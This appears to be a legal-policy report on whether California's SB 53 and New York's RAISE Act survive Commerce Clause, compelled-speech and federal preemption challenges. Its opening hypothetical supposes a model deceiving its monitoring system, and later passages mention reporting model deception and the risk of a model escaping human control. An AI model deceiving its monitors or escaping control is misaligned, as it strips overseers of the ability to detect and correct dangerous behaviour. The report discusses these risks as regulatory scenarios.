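To test the complaint about a patchwork of state rules, suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 March 2027, engineers at a large developer find that a model has deceived its monitoring system in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Both laws define this as a critical safety incident.

New York allows 72 hours, so the developer must report by 9 a.m. on Thursday, 4 March. California allows 15 days from discovery, so its deadline is 16 March. A developer that reports to both offices by Thursday morning meets both deadlines. It must file twice, but it can reuse the same facts and analysis because the two laws define an incident the same way.

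After three days, the engineers may not know why the model behaved as it did, and they may report something that turns out to be harmless. But the developer could report to New York on Thursday and use the 12 days left before California's deadline to investigate before reporting there.

In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law that required trucks to use a particular kind of mudguard. A truck arriving from a state with a different standard might have needed two to four hours of work to change its mudguards. A developer reporting an incident does not face this kind of conflict, because it can follow one state's rules without breaking the other's.

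The same approach works for safety frameworks, since one detailed enough for New York should also satisfy California.

The example weakens the patchwork argument but gives some support to Thierer's complaint about large states. If developers organise their incident response around the shortest deadline, New York's deadline will in practice become the national one. Since *Ross*, however, such influence has not been enough to invalidate a law.

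More state laws could increase the burden. If 20 states each defined an incident differently, a developer would have to analyse the same event 20 times. One state might require a company to keep secret what another required it to publish. But a judge reviewing SB 53 would mainly consider the laws that exist. If other states copied SB 53 exactly, developers would have more filings to make but no conflicting requirements.

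### Weighing the costs against the benefits

None of these critics gives a dollar estimate for SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act. Thierer cites two studies of AI compliance costs by the policy analyst Will Rinehart but does not repeat their figures. The numbers critics do use are for other laws. Some come from *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, an opinion piece by Frazier and Thierer that calls for Congress to override state AI laws.

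| Estimate | Who made or cited it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 30,000 lost jobs and $5.5 billion in lost output | Independent analysis cited by Frazier and Thierer | Colorado's original AI Act |
| Possibly hundreds of millions of dollars a year for local government agencies | Legislative committee summary cited by Perault and Ramaswamy | California's AB 1018 |
| $6,000 or more in legal fees for an average start-up | Frazier and Thierer | One change to a privacy policy |
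| 12% fall in small companies' profits, against less than 5% for large ones | Study cited by Perault and Ramaswamy | Europe's privacy law |
| $290 million to $348 million in building costs, and 9.2% higher production costs | The pork producers' complaint in *Ross* | Proposition 12 |

None of these figures can serve as an estimate of the cost of SB 53. Estrada (2025) thought in *Artificial Authority* that Colorado's original act invited scrutiny under the dormant Commerce Clause, but that act covered far more businesses than the few companies that train frontier models.

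Applying the *Pike* test without a published estimate of compliance costs requires assuming a figure. If SB 53 applies to ten large developers and each needs ten extra employees at $500,000 a year per employee, each developer would spend $5 million a year, for a total of $50 million. This is probably too high, since the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, $5 million is about 1% of revenue, and for the largest developers it is much less.

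The challenge would probably fail here, before a court weighed burdens against benefits, because the cost of extra staff is a compliance cost. In the pork case, the Ninth Circuit had said that higher compliance costs alone are not a significant burden on interstate commerce. Roberts thought the producers had alleged more than that, but he too distinguished compliance costs from wider harm to the national market.

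If a court did weigh the two sides, the result would depend on how likely and how severe a catastrophe is. To justify a cost of $50 million a year on purely financial grounds, SB 53 would have to prevent an average of $50 million in damage a year. If the disaster caused $1 billion in damage, the law's threshold, SB 53 would have to reduce its annual chance by five percentage points, which is implausible for a disclosure law. For a $100 billion disaster, a reduction of 0.05 percentage points would be enough, or about 0.4 points if a judge counted only harm to Californians, who make up about 12% of the US population.

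Nobody can measure such small changes in the chance of something that has never happened. This uncertainty helps the states, because the challenger must show that the burden is clearly excessive. Perault and Ramaswamy offer no evidence that the benefit is illusory, though they may be right that paperwork does little for safety. Beyond requiring paperwork, the laws let an attorney general hold a company to its published precautions, and they require companies to report serious incidents that officials might otherwise never hear of.

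### What a challenger would have to prove

The most useful evidence would show that a developer delayed, withheld or redesigned a product nationwide because of one of these laws. Internal documents from the time would be more convincing than later testimony. If SB 53 has already had this effect, some developer should be able to show it. Predictions would be less persuasive, since four justices in *Ross* dismissed the alleged harm to interstate commerce as a "speculative possibility".

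The challenger would also have to show that the state law caused the change. A large developer may publish a framework because its customers expect one, because European rules require something similar, or because it had already promised before 2026 to do so. A court would want to know what the company would not have done without SB 53 or, in a case against New York, what the RAISE Act added for a company already complying with California's law.

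A challenger could also offer evidence that the laws do little good, such as proof that state officials never read the incident reports or that frameworks have not changed how any company behaves. *Pike* also allows a challenger to argue that a state could achieve its aim with less effect elsewhere. For instance, California makes no allowance for a report already filed with New York. Accepting a copy would save developers some work, but probably not enough to decide a case.

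Proof of protectionism would help a challenger far more, because courts would then apply a rule that few laws survive instead of a lenient balancing test. The challenger would need speeches, emails or drafting records showing that legislators chose the thresholds to protect local companies. Frazier and Thierer claim that Governor Newsom habitually signs AI bills explicitly meant to have nationwide effects. That might show an ambition to lead the country, but it is not evidence of favouring Californian companies.

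The choice of plaintiff also matters. According to the Ninth Circuit, the trial court in the cardroom litigation ruled that the Californian owners could not sue on behalf of casino owners in other states. A San Francisco developer might likewise struggle to sue over harm to its out-of-state rivals or their customers. The Justice Department's support does not guarantee success either, since the federal government argued on the losing side in the pork case.

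A party that sues should put its best facts in the complaint. In *Iowa Pork Producers Association v. Rob Bonta*, a later challenge to Proposition 12, producers argued on appeal that California's detailed regulations made the law more discriminatory. The judges refused to consider the regulations because the producers had not presented them to the trial court.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested in *Ross* that challengers might also invoke other parts of the Constitution, including the Full Faith and Credit Clause, which requires states to respect each other's laws. He took no position on whether such challenges would succeed. He gave the example of Ohio, which expressly allowed farming methods that Proposition 12 penalised. To make a similar argument, an AI developer would need a state law that expressly protected what California or New York forbids. The nearest example in Thierer's testimony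 is Montana's "right to compute" law, which protects access to computing resources but does not conflict with a requirement to publish a safety framework.

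## Whether the disclosure duties are compelled speech

The duty to publish a safety framework is the part of SB 53 and the RAISE Act most likely to fail in court. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and this duty requires a company to write publicly about a danger whose size experts dispute. The laws' other duties are safer because most of them call for plain facts, involve confidential reports to the state, or only forbid lying.

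No developer appears to have challenged either law as compelled speech, and the Justice Department would have trouble making that claim on a company's behalf. But appeals courts have ruled on several similar laws, most recently in November 2026, and the Ninth Circuit is now deciding whether California may require xAI to describe its training data. These rulings are also relevant to the Commerce review's disclosure criterion.

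### Three levels of review

*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that a court may apply to such laws.

| Test | Where it applies | What the law must do | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what someone says | Serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it | The law falls |
| Intermediate scrutiny, from *Central Hudson* (1980) | Commercial speech | Directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary | Either side can win |
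| *Zauderer* (1985) | Commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | Be reasonably related to a substantial interest, and not be unjustified or unduly burdensome | The law stands |

Courts apply strict scrutiny to compelled speech by default. To get a more lenient test, a state must persuade the court that the required speech is commercial. Advertising is the clearest example of commercial speech, but the Ninth Circuit has also included product information that helps people decide what to buy or use.

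The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to mention the costs, because an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding plain facts about his own services.

The Court limited this test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had ordered licensed pregnancy centres that opposed abortion to post a notice saying that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice concerned the state's services, not the centres' own, and because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". It also rejected a requirement that unlicensed centres tell visitors they were unlicensed. Although the notice was factual, California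 had shown only a hypothetical harm, and a centre might have had to print the notice in 13 languages. The majority said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings.

Judges have since disagreed about what makes a fact controversial. In 2019, the Ninth Circuit upheld a local rule that made shops warn customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. Later panels rejected cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and about acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some cooked foods, because scientists disputed the risk.

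The choice of test often decides the case. X Corp., which runs the social network X, challenged a California law requiring reports on content moderation. The trial judge applied *Zauderer*, under which California only had to show that the reports were reasonable, and let the law stand. The Ninth Circuit ruled for X after applying strict scrutiny to the same reports, which meant California had to show that no less intrusive law would achieve its goal.

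### When companies must give opinions about harm

The law challenged in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) made social media companies report to the state on whether and how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation. The Ninth Circuit held that these reports went beyond commercial speech because they forced companies to reveal their views on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". It held this even though a company could have reported that it had no definition of hate speech. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce those reporting requirements.

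One passage in the ruling also helps the frontier laws. The judges said that a platform's existing terms of service and moderation policies may be commercial speech. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit, pointed this out in a brief supporting California against xAI. A safety framework partly describes existing company policy, so California could rely on this passage. But a framework must also set out how the company judges a danger that the state has defined, which is closer to what the court rejected.

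*NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) concerned California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which required companies to write a report on the risks to children, and a plan to reduce those risks, before launching an online service that children were likely to use. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement because it made businesses "opine on and mitigate" the risk of children seeing harmful content. The court did so even though the reports were confidential and companies had to hand them over only if the attorney general asked, so confidentiality alone does not exempt a required report from First Amendment review.

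These reports are very similar in form to a safety framework, since both require a company to assess a risk and plan how to reduce it. The court accepted that a duty to measure and disclose other kinds of risk might be permissible, but objected to this one because it concerned children's exposure to disfavoured speech. A safety framework covers risks such as whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent, and engineers can assess those without judging the worth of other people's opinions.

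A judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later blocked the whole Act (*Order Granting Plaintiff's Second Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2025). The Ninth Circuit heard California's appeal in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *SCOTUS Precedent Shades California's Internet Safety Injunction* (2026). In June, Sokhansanj and Arnold still treated the 2024 ruling on risk reports as a guide to how courts would view AI transparency laws.

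### The climate-disclosure ruling of November 2026

The Ninth Circuit's newest ruling is more worrying for defenders of the frontier laws, because it concerned a risk unrelated to online speech. California's SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires those with more than $500 million to publish a report every two years on the financial risks they face from climate change.

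On 9 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit refused to block the requirement that companies report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). It held that the requirements to report indirect emissions, such as those of suppliers and customers, and to file SB 261 risk reports probably violated the First Amendment. Stempel (2026), in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, called the ruling a partial victory for the US Chamber of Commerce and the other business groups that sued. Companies still had to file their first emissions reports the next day, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026).

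The result suggests a distinction between requiring a company to measure its own conduct and requiring it to predict a wider danger, with the second more vulnerable to a compelled-speech challenge. A safety framework would partly fall in the second category because, like an SB 261 report, it requires a large company to publicly assess a serious and disputed risk and explain its response.

California could point out that a climate-risk report mainly tells investors how climate change might hurt the company. A framework is more like a safety warning because it covers how the company's own product might hurt other people. Climate change has also divided American politics for decades, whereas the dispute over the risk of an AI catastrophe is newer and splits the parties less clearly. Still, a developer could cite the draft executive order's reference to a "purely speculative suspicion" as evidence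 that the subject is controversial.

### New York's cases

In *X Corp. v. James*, filed in June 2025, X challenged New York's Stop Hiding Hate Act, which requires content-moderation reports much like those the Ninth Circuit had rejected in California. No appeals court appears to have ruled on the case yet. The Act is no more like a safety framework than California's law was, but a Second Circuit decision, unlike Ninth Circuit rulings, would bind any federal trial judge in New York who heard a challenge to the RAISE Act.

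The Second Circuit has been friendlier to required disclosures. In *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell* (2001), it used *Zauderer* to uphold Vermont's labels for products containing mercury, even though the state's aim was to protect the environment rather than to correct misleading advertising. In *Volokh v. James* (2025), the court considered a New York law that makes social networks publish a policy on hateful conduct. It was prepared to apply *Zauderer* if the law only made networks disclose their own policies, and asked New York's highest court whether that was all the law required.

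A trial judge in Manhattan took a similar approach in October 2025, dismissing retailers' challenge to a law that makes shops tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. The RAISE Act requires much more explanation than that law's one-line notice, but New York would probably still start from a better position than California.

### xAI's suit over training data

xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013 is the nearest thing to a test of SB 53, because it concerns what an AI developer must publish about its own models. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI offered to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The law has no size threshold and covers releases back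 to January 2022, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

xAI filed the suit on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It set out its arguments in xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026):

- **Trade secrets.** The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without compensation. xAI argued that information about its datasets is property, and that publication would destroy its value by showing rivals how to copy or improve on its models.
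- **Speech.** xAI argued that the law compels specific content and discriminates by viewpoint, partly because it exempts models built for security, aviation and defence, and partly because a legislative analysis spoke of exposing biased data. It said the law would fail even intermediate scrutiny, because consumers care how a model performs and not what went into it.
- **Vagueness.** The law does not define "dataset" or "data point". xAI said it could not tell whether a summary should run to 100 words or 100 pages.

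Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. The trade-secret claim failed at that stage because xAI had not identified its secrets precisely enough, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). Bernal criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" (quoted in Bloomberg Law).

The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) gives Bernal's reasoning on speech at length. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between competing models. He rejected the viewpoint argument because the language about bias came from a labour federation that supported the bill, and nothing in the statute is meant to change a model's output.

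Bernal then chose intermediate scrutiny over *Zauderer*. He said he might be inclined to find the summaries factual and uncontroversial, but the Supreme Court has rarely applied *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. Under the tougher test, xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning but not the likelihood required for an injunction. Later evidence might show that the summaries do little for consumers or that the law requires more disclosure than necessary. On vagueness, Bernal thought the list of topics made the duty clear enough for now.

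xAI appealed. It wants strict scrutiny, and argues that commercial speech covers only speech that proposes a sale. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology replied that companies rarely want to make the disclosures that laws require of them, and that drug makers must still list side effects. The group also noted that xAI had been happy to compare training data to ingredients when arguing about trade secrets. Another supporter of California is a free-speech organisation. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, it said governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products.

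The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Bernal has paused the case in his court, and AB 2013 remains in force.

The training-data summary required by AB 2013 is closer to the factual disclosures in SB 53 than to a safety framework, because it describes what a developer did, while a framework also covers what might go wrong. The frontier laws are better protected against the trade-secret claim because both let a developer redact trade secrets, which AB 2013 has no procedure for.

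xAI's own argument about consumers would also be awkward to repeat against SB 53. The company told Bernal that reports on a model's performance are more useful than lists of data, and complained that AB 2013 "does not compel developers to alert the public to risks or dangers". SB 53 does roughly that. xAI published its own frontier AI framework on 30 December 2025, the day after it sued over AB 2013.

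### What the appeal could mean for SB 53

Lawyers quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* fear that the decision could reach well beyond training data. Whether it does depends on the court's reasoning as much as on who wins.

If the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and ruled for xAI, the framework duty would be hard to defend, since a framework calls for more judgement than a list of data sources. Even the short factual reports on new models might be struck down. If the court upheld AB 2013 under *Zauderer*, the reports would very likely survive, but a developer could still argue that catastrophic risk is too controversial a subject for that lenient test. A ruling for California under intermediate scrutiny would settle less, because the state would have to justify each law's scope separately. The court could also decide only that xAI's evidence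 was too weak for an injunction.

The climate ruling binds the panel hearing xAI's case, unless a larger Ninth Circuit panel or the Supreme Court overturns it. It may help California defend AB 2013, because the court let the state require companies to report facts about their own emissions.

### The four kinds of duty

| Duty | Test a court would probably apply | Risk of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework and risk-assessment summaries | Any of the three | High |
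| Publishing basic facts about a model | *Zauderer*, or intermediate scrutiny | Low |
| Reporting confidentially to the state | *Zauderer* for incidents; possibly a stricter test for risk summaries | Low for incidents, moderate for summaries |
| Not making false or misleading statements | Little or no protection for the speaker | Very low |

**Facts about a model.** The basic facts in a transparency report, such as a model's release date and languages, help customers decide whether to use the model, and a company would put them on a product page anyway. A developer could challenge the duty to state a model's "intended uses," and xAI has objected to similar wording in AB 2013, but a developer can describe its product's purpose without taking a position on anything controversial. The risk summaries that large developers must add raise the same problems as the framework.

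Confidential incident reports mostly describe events that have happened, such as the theft of a model's weights followed by a death. Airlines and drug makers have long had to report accidents and side effects to regulators. In *Pharmaceutical Research & Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report pricing information to the state, which publishes whatever is not a trade secret. The precedent is not entirely secure, because a request to suspend the ruling was pending before the Supreme Court in July 2026. xAI has tried to distinguish *Stolfi* by arguing that reporting to a government agency is different from publishing. That argument may help xAI against AB 2013, but it would also help the states defend incident reports, which go to government agencies.

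The requirement to report deception by a model is a little more open to a compelled-speech challenge, because the developer must judge whether the model's behaviour shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The requirement to submit regular summaries of risk from internal use is more vulnerable still. The summaries consist of assessments, and *NetChoice* shows that requiring a confidential assessment can trigger strict scrutiny. They also concern models that the company may not be selling, which makes them harder to describe as commercial speech.

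The laws' bans on false statements restrict speech rather than compel it. The government may ban misleading commercial speech, so a developer has no right to tell customers about safeguards that do not exist. The hardest case would be a noncommercial statement, such as a chief executive's essay on AI risk. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals, so some false statements are protected. But both frontier laws are much narrower, because they have a materiality requirement and a good-faith exemption.

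### The case against the framework duty

A developer would first argue that a framework is not commercial speech. The legislatures wanted to prevent disasters, and the document's main readers are officials, researchers and journalists, few of whom are choosing a product to buy. The framework must also cover models used only inside the company. If a judge accepted this argument, strict scrutiny would apply.

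The developer would then argue that the laws force it to give opinions, since it must decide when a model becomes dangerous and which precautions are adequate, and experts disagree about both. The states also chose the subject, so a company that thinks an AI takeover is science fiction must still explain how it approaches the risk of a model escaping human control, using the state's definition of catastrophe. The company may say that it considers the risk negligible, but a similar freedom was not enough to save the disclosure requirement in *X Corp.*

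Requiring publication is also hard to defend as the least intrusive method. California could collect the frameworks in confidence, as it does incident reports. It could also write its own warnings about AI or require particular precautions. Requiring precautions would burden developers more, but it would regulate their conduct rather than their speech. Under strict scrutiny, California would have to show why these alternatives would fail, and it has little evidence so far that published frameworks prevent disasters.

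### The states' defence

The states would answer that a framework describes a company's own product and how the company handles the product's dangers. The company chooses the thresholds and wording, and can add that it thinks the state's fears are exaggerated. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may be more suspicious of disclosures that undercut a company's message than of those that explain how a product works. Many developers published frameworks voluntarily, often to reassure customers and governments, so the message in them is largely the companies' own.

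The states can also describe the framework as a safety plan, like the accident-prevention plans that federal law requires from chemical plants that handle dangerous substances. If every such document triggered strict scrutiny, much ordinary safety regulation would be at risk. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a developer to follow its framework as well as publish it, so the writing requirement is part of regulating conduct. This is a good argument for making companies write a plan, but a weaker one for making them post it online.

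To defend the publication requirement, the states would argue that outsiders can catch mistakes a small state office would miss, and that customers can compare developers' precautions before trusting them with sensitive work. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports mandated transparency as a starting point for a technology that "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track". The states could also cite that pace of change to answer the claim that they should have required specific precautions.

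Under current case law, a challenge to SB 53's framework duty seems to have a roughly even chance of success. The Ninth Circuit has now ruled against three California laws that required companies to assess or discuss a disputed harm, and the climate ruling weakens the argument that the earlier cases were only about online speech. California's best hope is that judges will treat mass-casualty risks from a company's own product as a matter of safety. California would probably win under *Zauderer* and lose under strict scrutiny.

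The parts of a framework that describe existing practice, such as how a developer protects its model weights or uses outside assessors, are safer from a First Amendment challenge than the sections on danger thresholds and the adequacy of precautions, which call for opinion. New York's wording requires more speech than California's, but that difference probably matters less than the Second Circuit's precedents, which are more favorable to disclosure requirements.

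A developer would also find it easier to get a quick injunction on this claim than on the commerce claim, because courts generally treat a loss of free-speech rights as irreparable harm. Delay could still count against the developer, as it did against xAI in Minnesota.

### What would remain without the publication duties

If a court struck down one part of either law, it would apply that state's severability test to decide whether the rest could remain in force. In California, the remaining text must make grammatical sense, work on its own, and be something the legislature would have passed without the invalid part. SB 53 declares its provisions severable, which helps the state but is not conclusive. New York's courts ask whether the legislature would have wanted the rest of the law enforced or the whole law rejected, a test that dates to a 1920 opinion by Judge Benjamin Cardozo.

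If a court struck down the duty to publish a framework, the rest of each law should survive. Incident reporting and the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk do not depend on anyone publishing a framework. California would also keep its whistleblower protection, and New York would keep its disclosure statements, fees and new office.

How much of the framework requirement survived would depend on how narrowly the court ruled. SB 53 requires a large developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework, so a judge could strike down the duty to publish and leave the rest. The attorney general could still demand a copy during an investigation and seek a penalty if the company had departed from it. New York's office could collect frameworks in confidence under its power to add reporting requirements. But a developer could use *NetChoice* to challenge a duty to write down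 its assessment of a risk, even if the document stayed private. If that challenge succeeded, the duty to follow the framework would end too, because the law would no longer require a developer to have one.

Companies could keep publishing frameworks voluntarily and would still be liable for material falsehoods in them. They could also withdraw or weaken the frameworks without giving reasons, as they could before 2026.

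The first successful challenge might protect only the company that brought it. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges generally may not grant injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need. If one developer won against SB 53, the others would have to keep publishing the required disclosures until they got their own injunctions or California stopped enforcing the duty. A Ninth Circuit precedent would make their cases easy to win, though.

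## Bills in Congress that would displace or preserve the state laws

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law displacing SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Between May 2025 and July 2026, members of Congress and the White House proposed five plans that would have overridden the two laws at least in part. Two proposals published on 19 November 2026 would leave both laws in force.

### What a preemption clause can do

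A federal statute would avoid most of the problems that have held back the agencies and the Justice Department. Congress clearly has the power to regulate companies that sell AI models across state lines, so nobody would have to prove that the state laws burden interstate commerce. A judge would mainly have to interpret the statute's preemption clause.

In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution bars Congress from simply ordering states not to pass laws. A valid preemption clause must regulate private parties by giving them duties or rights. A clause paired with federal duties for AI developers easily passes that test. A ban on state AI laws without such duties might also pass if a judge read it as giving companies a right to be free of state rules, but it would be easier to challenge.

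Which state laws a preemption clause overrides depends on a few words. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) compares the usual phrases. A ban on state laws "relating to" AI would override any law connected to the subject. The federal law on spam email overrides only state laws that "expressly" regulate it, so a court looks at the text of the state law. Other wordings fall in between.

A clause can also be permanent or temporary. A temporary clause suspends a state law without repealing it, so the state can normally enforce the law again once the clause expires. Congress can also choose whether to replace the state law with a federal duty or leave nothing in its place. States may require more of developers than the federal duty does if it is a floor, but not if it is a ceiling.

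### The two attempts of 2025

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state laws that regulate AI models and systems. Laws that apply to everyone, such as those against fraud, were exempt. Bullock describes the plan as replacing the state laws with essentially nothing.

Budget bills can pass the Senate by a simple majority only if their provisions concern money, so senators turned the moratorium into a condition on broadband funding. On 1 July, they voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

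Neither state had enacted its frontier law yet. The House version would have stopped both states from enforcing their laws until 2035. The Senate version would have let them keep the laws if they gave up the money.

Republican leaders in the House tried again that autumn to override state AI laws, this time through the defence bill, which attracts unrelated provisions because Congress passes it every year. They dropped the idea in early December for lack of support, and Trump signed his executive order days later. They never published an agreed text, so its exact effect on the two laws is unknown.

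### The White House framework of March 2026

On 20 March 2026, the White House published the legislative recommendations that the order had called for. It asked Congress to override state laws that unduly burden AI and to stop states from regulating AI development. It also advised against creating a new federal AI regulator.

The framework was not a bill, but a bill based on it would very probably have displaced the main duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which fall on developers. The framework did not propose a comparable federal duty to publish safety frameworks.

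In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that Mythos had persuaded her to work on a federal bill with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock argues that the government had to improvise because no statute dealt with such risks.

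### The June draft

Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 4 June. Section 121 would bar states from continuing or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The bar would last three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

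The draft defines development as what a developer does before releasing a model, including training it and deciding whether it meets safety thresholds. Safety frameworks mostly cover those decisions, so the draft would override the framework requirements in both state laws. California and New York might be able to keep their rules on reporting incidents that happen after a model's release, because the draft exempts "post-deployment activities".

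Trahan's office wrote that the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law. The section headed "Federalization" would stop states from enforcing these laws. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) might give the impression that they would survive, because it lists the laws to be preempted separately, naming California's AB 2013 on training data.

Federal duties would replace the state ones. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft borrows heavily from the state laws, and Bullock found some passages copied almost word for word from SB 53. The draft would also require large developers to hire licensed outside organisations to assess their precautions. State attorneys general could enforce the federal rules.

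The federal transparency and assessment duties would also expire after three years. If the draft had become law on 1 January 2027 and Congress had taken no further action, the federal duties would have ended around 1 January 2030, when California and New York regained the power to enforce their own.

The dispute over the draft was mostly about whether it would override laws other than the three state frontier laws. Some commentators thought it would not, but Bullock disagreed because courts usually consider a state law's effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. On that approach, the draft might override some child-safety rules for chatbots if companies could comply only by retraining their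 models.

Opposition came from both sides. DLA Piper reported that the House Democratic Commission on AI rejected the draft within hours. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft would replace a state floor on regulation with a federal ceiling. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

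### The FRONTIER Act

After seven weeks of feedback, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill on 23 July with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. The FRONTIER Act drops the ban on state regulation of AI development. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) instead stops states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

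- disclosing how they manage catastrophic risk;
- outside audits and verification;
- reporting safety incidents.

The sponsors made this section much narrower than the June draft, but they also made it permanent. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as its targets. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, criticised the bill for permanently restricting the states.

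The bill does not define "new", and whether the two laws survive could depend on what it means. California could argue that an obligation is new only if a state creates it after Congress acts, in which case SB 53 would survive. It could also argue that "new" means going beyond the federal duties, which would save whatever parts of SB 53 match them. The sponsors evidently meant that states may not add their own obligations, whatever the date. A judge would probably lean towards the sponsors' reading, since the bill is supposed to create a uniform standard, but a summary from one member's office is weak evidence of what Congress meant. If the sponsors want to displace SB 53, they should delete "new".

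As its sponsors read it, the bill would override the states' requirements for frameworks and incident reporting, and most of their requirements for transparency reports. It would probably also override New York's requirement that large developers file a disclosure statement before operating in the state, because the bill mentions registration in connection with a model's release.

SB 53's whistleblower protection should survive because it regulates how employers treat their staff, which is outside the three areas. The protection matters because, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the FRONTIER Act gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. California could also try to save its duty to follow a published framework, since the bill's first area covers disclosing a framework but not following it. However, a judge might find the two duties hard to separate.

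The clause may leave states freer to pass tougher laws than SB 53. None of the three areas expressly covers a direct requirement to build a particular safeguard into a model. A developer challenging such a requirement would have to argue that it conflicted with the rest of the federal scheme.

The federal duties would be stronger than the state ones in several respects. Large developers would need an annual independent audit, and the very largest would need a licensed organisation to keep assessing whether their precautions were adequate. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, while SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation. State attorneys general who opted in could seek these penalties and receive the reports.

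The bill would cover a slightly different set of companies than SB 53 does. It would define a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A start-up that had spent $2 billion and earned $100 million would qualify, though its revenue would fall below SB 53's threshold of $500 million a year. A company with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent only $800 million on AI would be exempt from the federal framework duty, and by the sponsors' reading, California could not enforce its own.

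Large developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish a federal framework, but Section 9 would take effect immediately. Until then, on the sponsors' reading, no American law would require them to publish one, though most would presumably leave their existing frameworks online. Congress could close this gap by keeping the state duties in force until the federal ones began.

### The two proposals of 19 November

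Trahan published revisions to the FRONTIER Act on 19 November that would make its federal rules a minimum standard. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would remain enforceable, and states could set stricter rules. The bill as introduced does not include these revisions, and Congress would have to amend or replace it to adopt them.

On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and a limited emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Beyer said the three were still seeking advice on the text, so the wording of the bill's clause on state laws is not settled.

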